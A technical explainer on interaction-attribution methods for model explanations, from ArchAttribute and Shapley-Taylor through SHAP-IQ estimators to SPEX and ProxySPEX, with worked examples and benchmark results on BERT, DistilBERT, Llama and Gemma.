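They also checked how much the top pairs changed as they added random contexts to the average. The ranking quickly became stable after the first two contexts. This is only partial support, because the third context makes up only a third of the average and later ones even less.

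### Scoring the groups

ArchAttribute scores a group by its effect on an otherwise blank text. In the running example, "never fails" scores 2, although its interaction is 4.5. If a review says both "bad" and "awful", the second word adds little, so the interaction is positive even though both words are negative. Tsang and colleagues argue that a positive score for such a pair would confuse readers, so they use the interaction to find groups but not to score them.

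The phrase test on BERT, in which ArchAttribute had the highest correlation with SST's human labels, also included several methods that score interactions. A second test compared word scores with a linear model's coefficients in the same way, and ArchAttribute came first there too:

| Method | Words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.809 | 0.836 |
| SOC | 0.768 | 0.794 |
| MAHE | 0.673 | 0.702 |
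| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.754 | 0.286 |
| Integrated Hessians | not applicable | 0.128 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.168 | −0.018 |

The phrase test is weak evidence of how well the last three methods measure interactions because its labels describe the sentiment of a whole phrase, but these methods subtract what the words contribute separately. ArchAttribute has an advantage on this test because it keeps those contributions. However, ArchAttribute depends on how the model behaves on a few words surrounded by blanks, a weakness that Jin and colleagues demonstrated for direct feeding.

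MAHE (Model-Agnostic Hierarchical Explanations), an earlier method from *Can I trust you more?* (2018), starts with a linear surrogate, as LIME does, and adds interactions in steps. In a test on an LSTM sentiment classifier, crowd workers chose between a LIME explanation and one with a single interaction added. Five people judged each of 40 sentences, and the majority preferred the version with the interaction for 65% of them (p = 0.029). Tsang and colleagues later criticised MAHE because its groups can overlap. If two groups share a word, part of that word's effect can be moved from one group to the other without changing the surrogate's predictions, so the scores are not unique.

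### Indices with a maximum order

In the five-word example, the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices are also zero for every pair, because the interactions of 1 and −1 cancel. The Banzhaf index of each group of three is −0.5, so including larger groups would reveal that the words interact. Some indices therefore assign a value to every group of up to k words. They differ mainly in how they handle interactions among more than k words.

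The Shapley-Taylor index, by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, treats the largest permitted groups differently from the rest. Groups of fewer than k words get their Möbius coefficients, which describe their effects in an otherwise blank text. For a group of exactly k words, the rule is to add all the words of the text in a random order and compute the group's discrete derivative just before its first member arrives. The index is the average over all orders. With k = 2, each context C of a pair has the weight

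$$\frac{2}{n}\binom{n-1}{|C|}^{-1}$$

In a six-word sentence, the blank context gets a weight of 1/3 and the full context gets 1/15. The name comes from the Taylor series, in which derivatives at one point give the lower-order terms and a remainder covers everything else. Later studies of how language models use syntax rely on this index.

Faith-Shap, by Tsai and colleagues, instead fits a surrogate to the model. Shapley values are the coefficients of the best additive surrogate when the fit weights each mask correctly and exactly matches the scores of the full and blank texts. Faith-Shap extends this fit to include a term for every group of up to k words. Its weights favour masks that keep very few words or nearly all of them.

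Faith-Banzhaf makes the same kind of fit but weights all masks equally and doesn't require exact matches, so by definition it has the highest R² of any surrogate of its order. With k = 1, it is the surrogate that reached an R² of only 0.30 on "never fails".

Suppose that three words raise a score from 0 to 6 when all of them are present and have no effect otherwise. With a maximum order of two, the whole effect has to go to single words and pairs:

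| Index | Each word | Each pair | Sum over words and pairs | R² as a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2 | 3 | 15 | not intended |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1.5 | 3 | 13.5 | not intended |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.62 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 3 | 6 | 0.81 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.86 |

Faith-Banzhaf also has a constant term of 0.75. Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor puts too much weight on the largest groups and too little on smaller ones, but in this example zero is the correct value for a single word on its own. The negative word scores in Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf improve the overall fit, but a reader could easily think they mean that each word lowers the score. With k = 3, the three indices in the lower rows would give the group of three a value of 6 and everything else 0, so a pair's value depends on the maximum order as well as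 on the model.

### Estimating the indices from samples

Computing these indices exactly requires the score of every mask. For larger inputs, Dhamdhere and colleagues first selected the features with the highest marginal attributions and computed the index only for those. This shortcut can discard words that interact. For example, if each of two words alone raises the score by 1 but the two together leave it unchanged, both have a Shapley value of 0, so neither would be selected.

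Sampling masks avoids that choice. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) uses each sampled output to estimate the interaction of every group at once. For the Banzhaf index of a pair, with uniformly random masks, the estimate is the average of 4f(S), with a plus sign if the mask keeps both words or neither and a minus sign if it keeps only one. The same masks can be used for all 4,950 pairs in a 100-word text. The method works for the whole family of indices that includes Shapley and Banzhaf, and it comes with guarantees on the size of the error.

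The drawback is noise. If the scores are typically about 5 in size, each mask contributes about 20 or −20 to the average, so estimating an interaction to within about 0.1 takes some 40,000 masks, even if the interaction is small. For Shapley interactions, Thies and colleagues show that the bound on the variance grows by another factor of n for each order above two.

*SVARM-IQ* (2024) reduces the noise by sorting the outputs into groups before averaging them. For each pair, it groups outputs by which of the pair's two words are unmasked and how many other words are unmasked. A 100-word text has 4 × 99 = 396 averages per pair, and each new output updates one of them for every pair. The index is a weighted sum of these averages, with some weights negative. The same averages can produce several indices without further queries. For some mask sizes, the method evaluates every mask instead of sampling.

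*KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) has two versions that estimate the Shapley interaction index by regression. The simpler one fits all interactions up to order k at once, but its estimates don't converge to the index however many masks it uses. The other solves one regression for each order in turn, and its estimates converge. In tests by Thies and colleagues, KernelSHAP-IQ was the most accurate of the earlier estimators when many queries were available. It is impractical with few queries because a regression needs at least as many different masks as it has unknowns.

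Another way to reduce noise is to choose the masks so that unwanted effects cancel exactly. *CUBE* (Kim, Choi et al., 2026) pairs every mask with its opposite, which keeps the words that the first one hides. A pair's sign is the same in both masks, but the parity term of any single word changes sign, so single-word effects drop out of the estimate, as do all other parity terms of odd order. For 100 words, the smallest such design has 256 queries and covers every pair.

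The remaining error comes from other parity terms of even order. With B queries, the mean squared error of a pair's Fourier coefficient is at most 2/(B − 6) times the sum of the squares of those terms. If that sum is 1, 1,024 queries give a typical error of at most 0.04 in the coefficient, or 0.18 in the Banzhaf interaction. On models of tabular data, CUBE generally did better than several sampling methods, but the Faith-Banzhaf fit had the lowest average error at the largest budgets tested.

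### Why benchmarks stayed near 20 features

An index of maximum order k has an unknown for every group of up to k words. For a text of n words, that is about nᵏ/k! unknowns when n is much larger than k, so raising the order to k multiplies the number by roughly n/k. With 20 words, there are 211 unknowns up to pairs and 1,351 up to triples. With 100 words, there are 5,051 and 166,751. Ordinary least squares typically builds a matrix with a row and a column for each unknown. For groups of up to three words in a 100-word text, that matrix would have 27.8 billion entries and take up 222 gigabytes. SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ don't need such a matrix, but they still have to store an estimate for every group.

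Testing an estimator is harder than running it, because the test needs exact values to compare with. At 100 queries a second, computing these values for one input takes three hours with 20 features (about a million queries), nearly four days with 25, and four months with 30. A benchmark needs many inputs, and Thies and colleagues usually averaged results across 30 inputs per dataset.

Published benchmarks therefore long stayed near 20 features. For larger inputs, Thies and colleagues used models with a shortcut for computing exact interactions, such as decision trees and certain graph networks, or artificial functions with known coefficients. No such shortcut exists for a language model with a long prompt, so good results on these benchmarks don't establish how accurate the estimates are for that case. Their estimator, ProxySHAP, trains decision trees on the model's outputs on masked inputs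 instead of fitting a separate unknown for every group.

### Gradients instead of masks

Access to a model's weights makes it possible to avoid masking altogether. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced Integrated Hessians, which extends integrated gradients to pairs. It treats a word's integrated-gradients score, a sum of gradients along a path, as a function of the input and applies the method again. The result is the effect of word j on the score of word i:

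$$\psi_{ij}(x)=\phi_j\big(\phi_i(f,\cdot),x\big)$$

Here φ stands for integrated gradients. The calculation uses second derivatives, which measure how the gradient for one word changes when another word changes. At each point on the path, one extra backward pass per word gives that word's second derivatives with all the others, so the number of passes grows with n, whereas the number of ArchDetect queries grows with n². But each pass takes more computation and memory than an ordinary run, and *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) calls the computational demands of second-derivative methods prohibitive.

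Integrated Hessians also works with fewer models. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the method finds no interactions unless a smoother function replaces ReLU. The method also can't be used on a model available only through an interface that returns text or probabilities, and it covers only pairs. Its scores do add up to the full change in the model's output. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* lists this as one of the five formal requirements, out of six, that the method meets.

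Another problem is that part of an interaction ends up in the scores of single words. Baniecki and colleagues demonstrate this with the function x₁ + x₁x₂², using zero as the baseline for both inputs. When both inputs equal 1, the first term and the interaction each contribute 1. Integrated Hessians assigns only 4/9 to the interaction, adds 1/9 to the individual effect of x₁, and gives x₂ an individual effect of 4/9, although x₂ has no effect by itself.

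### The influence of one word on another's score

The Metagame method, by Baniecki and colleagues, avoids this leakage by keeping word i in place while the other words vary. It can use any attribution method that works on masked text. Write φᵢ(R) for the attribution of word i when the mask keeps the set R. The influence of word j on word i is

$$\varphi_{j\to i}=\sum_{S}\frac{1}{(n-1)\binom{n-2}{|S|}}\big[\phi_i(S\cup\{i,j\})-\phi_i(S\cup\{i\})\big]$$

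where S runs over every set of the remaining words. This is the Shapley value of word j in a game whose payoff is the attribution of word i. The individual effect of i is its attribution when all other words are masked.

With Shapley values as the attribution method, "never" scores −1 when it is the only word kept and 1.25 when "fails" is kept too, so the influence of "fails" on "never" is 2.25. The influence of "never" on "fails" is also 2.25, because the score of "fails" rises from −1.5 to 0.75. The two influences add up to the interaction of 4.5. Baniecki and colleagues prove that this sum always equals the Shapley-Taylor value of the pair with k = 2. If the attribution method uses gradients, one word can influence the other's score more than the reverse.

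For language models, the attributions came from AttnLRP, which passes the output score backwards through a transformer and divides it among the input tokens. Each masked prompt then gives an attribution for every token it keeps, whereas ordinary masking gives only one number per prompt. The number of masks was 32(d − 1) for a prompt of d tokens, or 1,248 for 40 tokens. But each mask needs backward passes as well as forward ones, and the method needs access to the model's weights. Any errors in the attributions also carry over into the results.

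The experiment used 21 prompts and eight versions of Google's open-weight model Gemma 3, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. People had labelled two to four interacting token pairs in each prompt. In one prompt, the model had to decide whether a recipe with honey butter suits a vegan guest. Baniecki and colleagues highlight the interactions the method found between "is" and "vegan" and between "honey" and "butter". Both pairs are neighbouring words, but the answer depends on "vegan" together with "honey". In a radiology report, the attribution of "embolism" would have been higher without "pulmonary" in front of it.

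To measure success, they ranked all directed pairs of tokens by the size of their interaction and counted how many labelled pairs appeared in the top K%, for K up to 15. For comparison, they also ranked the pairs by the absolute sum of the two tokens' ordinary AttnLRP scores. Model size made no significant difference to the results.

The measure favours the new method because a labelled pair counts as found if either of its two directions ranks high enough. If all scores were random and independent, the new method would find about 28% of the labelled pairs in the top 15%, and the comparison method would find 15%. The comparison method also ranks a pair low when its tokens' opposite scores cancel. Baniecki and colleagues intended this because ordinary attributions can't reveal such interactions. They describe the language-model experiment as a qualitative showcase and say that a rigorous comparison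 would also have to measure faithfulness.

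## Sparse Fourier sampling for inputs of hundreds of words

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) estimates only the large Fourier coefficients, instead of a value for every group of words. The groups these coefficients belong to aren't known in advance, and most of the algorithm is devoted to finding them. Kang and colleagues presented SPEX in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference, and tested it on inputs of up to about 2,000 words.

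SPEX needs only the model's scores, so it also works with closed models such as GPT-4o mini. It chooses masks whose scores mix the coefficients in a known way, then separates the coefficients with an error-correcting code, which is normally used to repair data sent over a noisy channel.

### Evidence that few coefficients matter

The score on a 100-word text has 2¹⁰⁰ Fourier coefficients. If most of them mattered, no method could recover them from a practical number of queries. SPEX assumes that the coefficients are sparse, with at most a few hundred not close to zero, and that nearly all of these belong to groups of up to five words.

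Such assumptions can be checked on short inputs by computing every coefficient. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) did this for AND terms in *Learning to Understand*, using three models with about 20 features each: a tree-based model that diagnoses breast cancer, a BERT sentiment classifier and a BERT model that answers multiple-choice questions. Twenty features have just over a million Möbius coefficients. A few thousand of them were enough for an R² close to 1, and low-order coefficients were sufficient in nearly all cases.

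*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) counts an AND term as salient if its strength is more than 5% of the strongest term's. Networks trained for various tasks had only a few salient terms. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports similar sparsity in large language models. To keep the exact calculation manageable, the paper suggests restricting it to a small set of important input variables.

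This evidence concerns AND terms, but SPEX needs sparsity in parity terms. An AND of many words expands into a very large number of parity terms, so sparsity in AND terms implies sparsity in parity terms only if each AND contains few words.

For long texts, the evidence for sparsity is indirect. Butler and colleagues fitted a model to the outputs for masked versions of film reviews of 256 to 512 words. About 200 of the fitted model's Fourier coefficients were enough to preserve its faithfulness. A good approximation can therefore be sparse, but the part of the score it fails to predict may still consist of very many small coefficients.

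### The earlier search for AND terms

The 2024 paper also introduced a search algorithm called the Sparse Möbius Transform. It uses the fact that hiding a word removes every AND term that contains it. When Kang and colleagues hid "never" in "Her acting never fails to impress", a BERT classifier's score fell from 0.98 to −0.96.

Likewise, if hiding a set of words changes the score, at least one AND term must include a word from that set. This resembles group testing, which was first proposed to screen soldiers for syphilis by pooling their blood samples. The algorithm can work out which words each term contains by hiding many overlapping sets. For K terms of order at most t, the number of queries grows in proportion to K·t·log n. In simulations, the algorithm exactly recovered functions of 1,000 inputs with 100 AND terms.

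Those functions had no other terms. In a language model, the remaining coefficients are small but not zero, and together they act like noise on every score. If one step of a search for AND terms combines 256 scores that each have an error of about 0.1, the result has an error of about 1.6. A search for parity terms averages the scores, so the error is about 0.006. Parity coefficients are smaller than the AND weights they come from, by a factor of four for a pair and 32 for a group of five, but this offsets only part of the advantage of the lower error.

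The 2024 paper proves that a version of the algorithm tolerates noise, but the proof adds noise of a fixed size after the scores are combined, so it leaves out the errors that build up in that step. Kang and colleagues write in the SPEX paper that the earlier algorithm fails in practice because it amplifies noise.

### Adding coefficients into bins

A mask is a list of numbers m₁ to m_n, with 1 for each word to keep and 0 for each word to hide. SPEX chooses b random sets of words and stores each set as a row of a matrix M, with 1 for words in the set and 0 for the rest. It then queries the model on all 2ᵇ masks formed by adding any selection of these rows modulo 2, so each mask keeps the words that appear in an odd number of the selected sets.

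SPEX applies the Fourier transform to these 2ᵇ scores as if the model had only b inputs. Each of the resulting values, or bins, is a sum of coefficients of the real function:

$$U(j)=\sum_{k\,:\,Mk=j}F(k)$$

Here k is a group of words, written as a list of 0s and 1s. Mk records whether the group shares an odd or even number of words with each of the b sets. Groups with the same Mk are mixed together in the same bin, which is called aliasing in signal processing.

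Take a function of three words with only two non-zero coefficients:

$$f(m)=2(-1)^{m_1+m_2}+(-1)^{m_3}$$

The coefficient is 2 for the pair {1, 2} and 1 for word 3 alone. Let M = [1 0 0], a single set that contains only word 1. The two resulting masks give a score of 3 when everything is hidden and −1 when only word 1 remains. The transform takes half the sum of these scores, which is 1, and half their difference, which is 2. The first value is the sum of the four coefficients for groups without word 1, and the second is the sum of the four for groups with word 1. Each of these sums is a bin, and SPEX calls a bin with only one non-zero coefficient, as both have here, a singleton. At this point SPEX has the two values but not the groups they belong to.

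The experiments used b = 8, which gives 256 bins. If 100 large coefficients fall into 256 bins at random, each has about a 68% chance of being the only one in its bin. SPEX repeats the procedure with three independent matrices, which raises the chance that a coefficient is alone at least once to about 97%.

### Identifying the group by its sign changes

To identify which group a bin holds, SPEX repeats the queries with a shift. A shift switches certain words in every mask, restoring those that were hidden and hiding those that were kept. A group's coefficient changes sign only if the group contains an odd number of the switched words.

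Switching each of the three words in turn gives the following values:

| Word switched | Words kept in the two masks | Scores | First bin | Second bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none; 1 | 3; −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1; none | −1; 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2; 1 and 2 | −1; 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 3; 1 and 3 | 1; −3 | −1 | 2 |

The first bin changes sign only for word 3, so it holds word 3 with coefficient 1. The second bin changes sign for words 1 and 2 but not for word 3, so it holds the pair {1, 2} with coefficient 2. The Banzhaf interaction of the pair is (−2)² × 2 = 8.

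With three words the saving is trivial, because the table uses six of the eight possible masks. With 100 words and 256 masks per shift, switching each word separately takes 101 × 256 = 25,856 queries for each matrix, including the unshifted masks. This is far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ possible masks, but SPEX can use even fewer queries by switching many words at once.

### Replacing single-word shifts with a code

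If the input has seven words and the group contains only one of them, three shifts are enough to identify it. Each word gets a binary number from 001 to 111, and each shift switches all the words with a 1 in one of the three positions. Word 5 is 101, so its coefficient changes sign under the first and third shifts but not the second. Writing 1 for each sign change and 0 for no change gives the word's number.

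Three shifts are too few for larger groups. For example, words 3 and 6 are 011 and 110 in binary. The middle shift switches both words, which leaves the sign unchanged, so the pair produces the same pattern as word 5 (101).

A BCH code, named after Bose, Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem, needs about t·log₂ n shifts to give every group of up to t words in an n-word text a different pattern. With t = 5, as in the experiments, 40 shifts replace 100 for a 100-word text, and 55 replace 1,000 for a 1,000-word text.

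In communications, the sender adds check bits to a message, and the receiver uses them to find and correct wrong bits. In SPEX, the message is the list of 0s and 1s that marks the words in the group, and the sign changes supply the check bits. SPEX has only the check bits, so it fills in zeros for the message and lets the decoder correct them. Each word in the group counts as one error, because its entry should be 1. Noise in the scores can also produce wrong signs, each of which counts as another error.

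The decoder is guaranteed to recover the group if the number of words in it plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. With t = 5, it can recover a pair despite three wrong signs, but recovery of a group of five is guaranteed only if every sign is right. Kang and colleagues chose t = 5 because most of the large coefficients involved fewer than five words.

The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, a standard method for BCH codes, allows decoding without a search through the 75 million groups of five words in a 100-word text. It computes a polynomial from the check bits, and its roots give the positions of the errors. A shifted value close to zero could easily have the wrong sign, so SPEX's decoder tries several versions of the check bits, starting with the most likely.

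The algorithm accepts a decoded group only if the group belongs in the bin that produced it and its expected sign changes correlate strongly with the bin's values. It then estimates the group's coefficient by undoing the expected sign changes and averaging the values.

### Separating coefficients that share a bin

Some bins hold more than one large coefficient. In the example, this happens with M = [1 0 1], the set of words 1 and 3. The pair {1, 2} and word 3 each share exactly one word with this set, so both coefficients fall into the second bin, giving it a value of 2 + 1 = 3. Switching only word 1, 2 or 3 changes this value to −1, −1 or 1, respectively. Without noise, a singleton would keep the same absolute value, so this bin must hold more than one coefficient.

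The coefficient of {1, 2} is already known from the first matrix to be 2, and it contributes 2, −2, −2 and 2 to the four values. Subtracting these contributions leaves 1, 1, 1 and −1. The sign changes only for word 3, so word 3 has a coefficient of 1.

SPEX does this across all three matrices in a procedure called message passing:

1. Try to decode every bin.
2. Average the estimates of each group found, since several matrices may have found it.
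3. Subtract the group's contribution from its bin in each matrix.
4. Try to decode those bins again, and stop when no new groups appear.

The groups and their coefficients form the surrogate. Converting it to AND terms, Shapley values or interaction indices takes no further queries.

### The number of queries

With C matrices, the number of queries is roughly

$$C\cdot 2^b\cdot t\log_2 n$$

For C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, this gives about 25,500 queries for 100 words and 38,000 for 1,000. The actual counts are higher because BCH codes come in fixed sizes and each matrix also needs its unshifted masks. Kang and colleagues list 31,488 queries for inputs of 93 to 215 words and 43,008 for inputs of 974 to 1,992 words. Butler and colleagues give a lower figure of about 20,000 for 100 features.

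At 100 queries a second, 31,488 queries take a little over five minutes, while computing all Möbius coefficients up to order five takes nine days. A text ten times as long needs 37% more queries. The masks don't depend on the model's outputs, so a user with enough hardware can run all the queries at once.

Lowering b saves queries but makes the bins more crowded. With b = 4, a 100-word text takes only 1,968 queries, but each matrix has 16 bins instead of 256, and the noise in each bin is about four times as large. Kang and colleagues report that even then SPEX often beat linear and pairwise surrogates.

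SPEX did less well in tests by Butler and colleagues, who compared it with LASSO, a linear fit that sets weak coefficients to zero, using 2n·log₂ n to 8n·log₂ n queries. For HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, the largest budget is about 3,000 to 7,000 queries. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger budgets. Some of the models were different, including the Llama used for HotpotQA, which had 8 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, but the results suggest that SPEX usually needs its full budget of tens of thousands of queries.

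### Faithfulness on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues used three datasets. The first contains 160 film reviews, 20 in each of eight length groups, with words as features. Most of the reviews come from IMDB, and a few short ones come from SST. The model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned for sentiment.

The other two were 100 questions from HotpotQA, with sentences as features, and 100 from DROP, with words as features. DROP questions require operations such as counting or adding up facts from a paragraph. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, answered both sets.

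The marginal baselines were LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values, and the interaction indices were Faith-Shap, Faith-Banzhaf and Shapley-Taylor. Each method learned from a fixed number of masks and then predicted the score on 10,000 random masks per input. The table shows R² for selected lengths, and its last column gives the average number of coefficients in the SPEX surrogate.

| Dataset | Features | SPEX | Best marginal method | Best interaction index | SPEX coefficients |
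|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Film reviews | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 209 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 150 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | not feasible | 118 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | not feasible | 100 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible | 82 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 108 |
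| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 96 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 79 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible | 73 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 77 |
| DROP | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | not feasible | 59 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | not feasible | 36 |

SPEX beats the marginal methods at every length. The ICML paper's abstract reports an advantage of up to 20% on large inputs, meaning percentage points of R². The gap narrows as texts grow, from 21 points for reviews of 64 to 127 words to 12 for the longest reviews, and from 24 points for DROP inputs of 128 to 255 words to 7 for the longest DROP inputs. It is 10 points for the longest HotpotQA inputs. A chart of the same comparison shows slightly smaller gaps for reviews, falling from 19 points to 9.

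Where the interaction indices are feasible to compute, the best of them performs about as well as SPEX. Faith-Banzhaf is slightly ahead on medium-length HotpotQA inputs, so SPEX's main advantage is that it can handle longer texts. For short inputs, Kang and colleagues suggest skipping the code and fitting all low-order Fourier coefficients directly with LASSO. They found this was usually more faithful than Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf.

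The results for the shortest inputs are weak evidence of how well the search works. SPEX used 16,128 queries for inputs of 8 to 11 features and 21,504 for inputs of 12 to 36. An input of 14 features has only 16,384 possible masks, so for most of the shortest group, computing all the coefficients exactly by querying every mask would have taken fewer queries.

Another caveat is that DistilBERT reads at most 512 tokens. If the experiment cut off the longest reviews at that point, as is usual, the remaining words had no effect on the score, and finding the interactions was easier than the length of the reviews suggests. The DROP results don't have this problem, because Llama accepts much longer inputs.

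The surrogates' sizes are more informative. For reviews of over 1,000 words, SPEX used 82 coefficients on average, far fewer than one per word, and still predicted the score better than any marginal method. The small number of coefficients alone doesn't show that the classifier is sparse, because SPEX can only return coefficients that stand out in one of its 768 bins. Its R² was 0.71, and coefficients too small to find may account for part of the unexplained 29% of the variance.

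### Removing the most influential words

A surrogate can also predict which words or sentences matter most. For r from 3 to 7, the removal test removed the set of r features that each method's surrogate predicted would change the model's score most, then measured the actual change relative to the size of the original score. Interactions can matter here because the r features with the highest individual scores aren't always the best set to remove. If two sentences contain the same fact, removing only one may have no effect, but removing both may change the answer.

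For inputs of 32 to 63 features, SPEX performed about as well as the pairwise indices on film reviews and better than all other methods on DROP and HotpotQA. For inputs of 64 to 127 features, where the pairwise indices were infeasible, it beat the marginal methods on all three datasets.

Removing the chosen features changed the score by roughly 80% to 220% of its original value for film reviews. On the two question-answering sets, the change was only about 0.3% to 1.5%, whichever method chose the features. These percentages depend on where the score's zero point lies, so they aren't comparable across tasks. They also don't show whether removing the features often changed the answers.

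When Butler and colleagues repeated the removal test with fewer masks (8n·log₂ n), SPEX beat LASSO on film reviews but not on HotpotQA, DROP or a set of captioned images.

### Computation time

An interpretation method has to process the model's scores after running the model. For SPEX, this processing grows roughly in proportion to s·d·n·log n, where n is the length of the text, s is the number of large coefficients and d is their maximum order. Methods that list every group need at least on the order of nᵈ steps. With d = 5, doubling n multiplies nᵈ by 32 but only slightly more than doubles the work for SPEX.

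In the film-review experiments, the running time of the interaction indices rose steeply with review length, while Kang and colleagues saw no such increase for SPEX. They also tried Shapley-Taylor on DROP and HotpotQA, but it didn't finish within 30 minutes. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) announce in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that SPEX is now part of SHAP-IQ, an open-source library that also includes many of the older indices.

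### When the assumptions fail

Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the function isn't sparse. Even a single AND term can cause this if it includes enough features. Suppose a score rises by 1 only when ten facts are all present. In the Fourier expansion, this becomes 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001 each. They are too small to stand out in the bins, and many belong to groups of more than five features.

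SPEX can achieve a high R² on half-masked texts and still miss an important combination in the original text. Random masks almost never keep all ten facts, so the rule contributes almost nothing to the variance, even though it may decide the answer on the full text.

There is also no proof that SPEX finds the largest coefficients. It is based on a 2014 algorithm for sparse Fourier transforms, but the original version failed on every problem in the study. Kang and colleagues made many practical changes and left the theoretical analysis to future work. The condition on the number of words and wrong signs guarantees that the decoder works for a single bin. It doesn't establish how many wrong signs a language model will produce, or how often message passing will go wrong after an early mistake.

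### Choosing masks during the search

SPEX chooses its masks in advance, so it uses as many queries on empty bins as on bins with large coefficients. Kang and colleagues suggest adaptive algorithms, which use early scores to choose later masks.

*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents two such algorithms for AND terms. Both start with one bin that contains every coefficient. They split it by hiding a set of words, discard any part whose coefficients add up to zero, and continue until each remaining bin holds a single coefficient. The version that needs fewer queries uses on the order of s·d·log(n/d) to find s terms of at most d words each in an n-word text. For 100 terms of up to five words in a 1,000-word text, that is about 3,800 queries, ignoring a constant factor. The paper proves that this is close to the minimum possible.

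However, these algorithms assume that scores are exact, that most coefficients are zero, and that the others never cancel. Erginbas and colleagues tested them on networks derived from digital circuits and metabolism. In a language model, the many small coefficients would keep almost any bin from adding up to exactly zero, so the algorithms could not discard it. It is also unclear how to limit the noise that made the 2024 method fail, now that the algorithms use AND terms again. The version that needs fewer queries has to wait for each answer before choosing the next mask, so it can't run its queries in parallel. The other version works in rounds and can run the queries within each round in parallel.

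It isn't clear how much adaptive masks can help when scores are noisy. *Tight L_∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (2026) lists as an open problem which natural classes of functions would let adaptive queries improve the best achievable worst-case rate.

Another way to save queries is to assume more about which coefficients are large. SPEX treats each group of words separately, so finding a large coefficient for three words doesn't help it find the coefficients of the pairs among them. ProxySPEX assumes that a group and its subsets tend to have large coefficients together, and reaches the same faithfulness as SPEX with about a tenth of the queries.

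## Learning a tree model of the masked outputs

To find interactions, ProxySPEX (Butler et al., NeurIPS 2025) gets the language model's scores on a few thousand random masks, trains decision trees to predict those scores, and computes Fourier coefficients from the trees without querying the language model again. The method saves queries only if trees can learn the scores from fewer masks than SPEX needs, and that depends on how the large coefficients relate to one another.

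### Large groups and their subsets

ProxySPEX assumes that groups with large coefficients usually have subsets with large coefficients too. Butler and colleagues measure how often this holds with the direct subset rate. Take the k largest Fourier coefficients and call the collection of their groups 𝓕ₖ. For each group, leave out one word at a time and find the share of the resulting smaller groups that are also in 𝓕ₖ. The rate is the average of these shares:

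$$\mathrm{DSR}(f,k)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{T\in\mathcal{F}_k}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\mathbf{1}\{T\setminus\{i\}\in\mathcal{F}_k\}$$

The term **1**{…} is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The empty set gets a share of 1 by convention.

In the paper's example, the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The first three groups have a share of 1. Leaving word 3 out of {1, 3} gives {1}, which is on the list, but leaving out word 1 gives {3}, which is not, so this group's share is 1/2. The rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

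Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task until its surrogate had an R² above 0.9. The direct subset rate was above 80% for every k they tried. A looser measure, which counts a group if it can be built one word at a time, in some order, with every intermediate group on the list, was close to 100%. A stricter measure, which requires every subset to be on the list, fell somewhat as k increased but stayed high.

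Single words count toward these rates almost automatically, because their only smaller subset is the empty set, which is on the list unless the average score is close to zero. If the 100 largest coefficients include the empty set and 60 single words, the rate is at least 61% whatever the other 39 groups are. A high rate also doesn't mean that the smaller groups interact in the everyday sense. A lone AND of five words spreads equally over 32 Fourier terms, so its rate is 100% even though no smaller group has an AND term of its own. This isn't a problem for ProxySPEX, which only has to find the Fourier terms. However, the two models tested don't generate text. They were DistilBERT and CLIP, which scores how well an image and a caption match.

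### Why trees can learn this pattern

A decision tree sorts masks by a series of splits. Each split separates masks that hide a certain word from masks that keep it, and each endpoint, or leaf, predicts one score. The usual training procedure is greedy, meaning that at each step it picks the split that reduces the squared error most.

For "never fails", the four scores have a variance of 1.80. Most of it comes from the pair, so splitting on "never" accounts for only 0.39 and splitting on "fails" for 0.14. The small effect of "never" is still enough for the tree to split on it first. The effect of "fails" is then −1.5 in one branch and +3 in the other, so splitting each branch on "fails" accounts for all the remaining variance, including the part that comes from the pair.

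ProxySPEX uses gradient-boosted trees, which add together many trees, training each new one to predict the errors left by the earlier ones. Different trees can capture different interactions. In tests on film reviews and on an artificial function that included every subset of each interacting group, boosted trees predicted the scores far better than LASSO, a neural network or a random forest. A random forest averages trees that are each trained to predict the whole score, which works poorly when the score is a sum of many interactions.

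### From masks to coefficients

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Draw masks at random, keeping each word with probability one half, and query the model on them.
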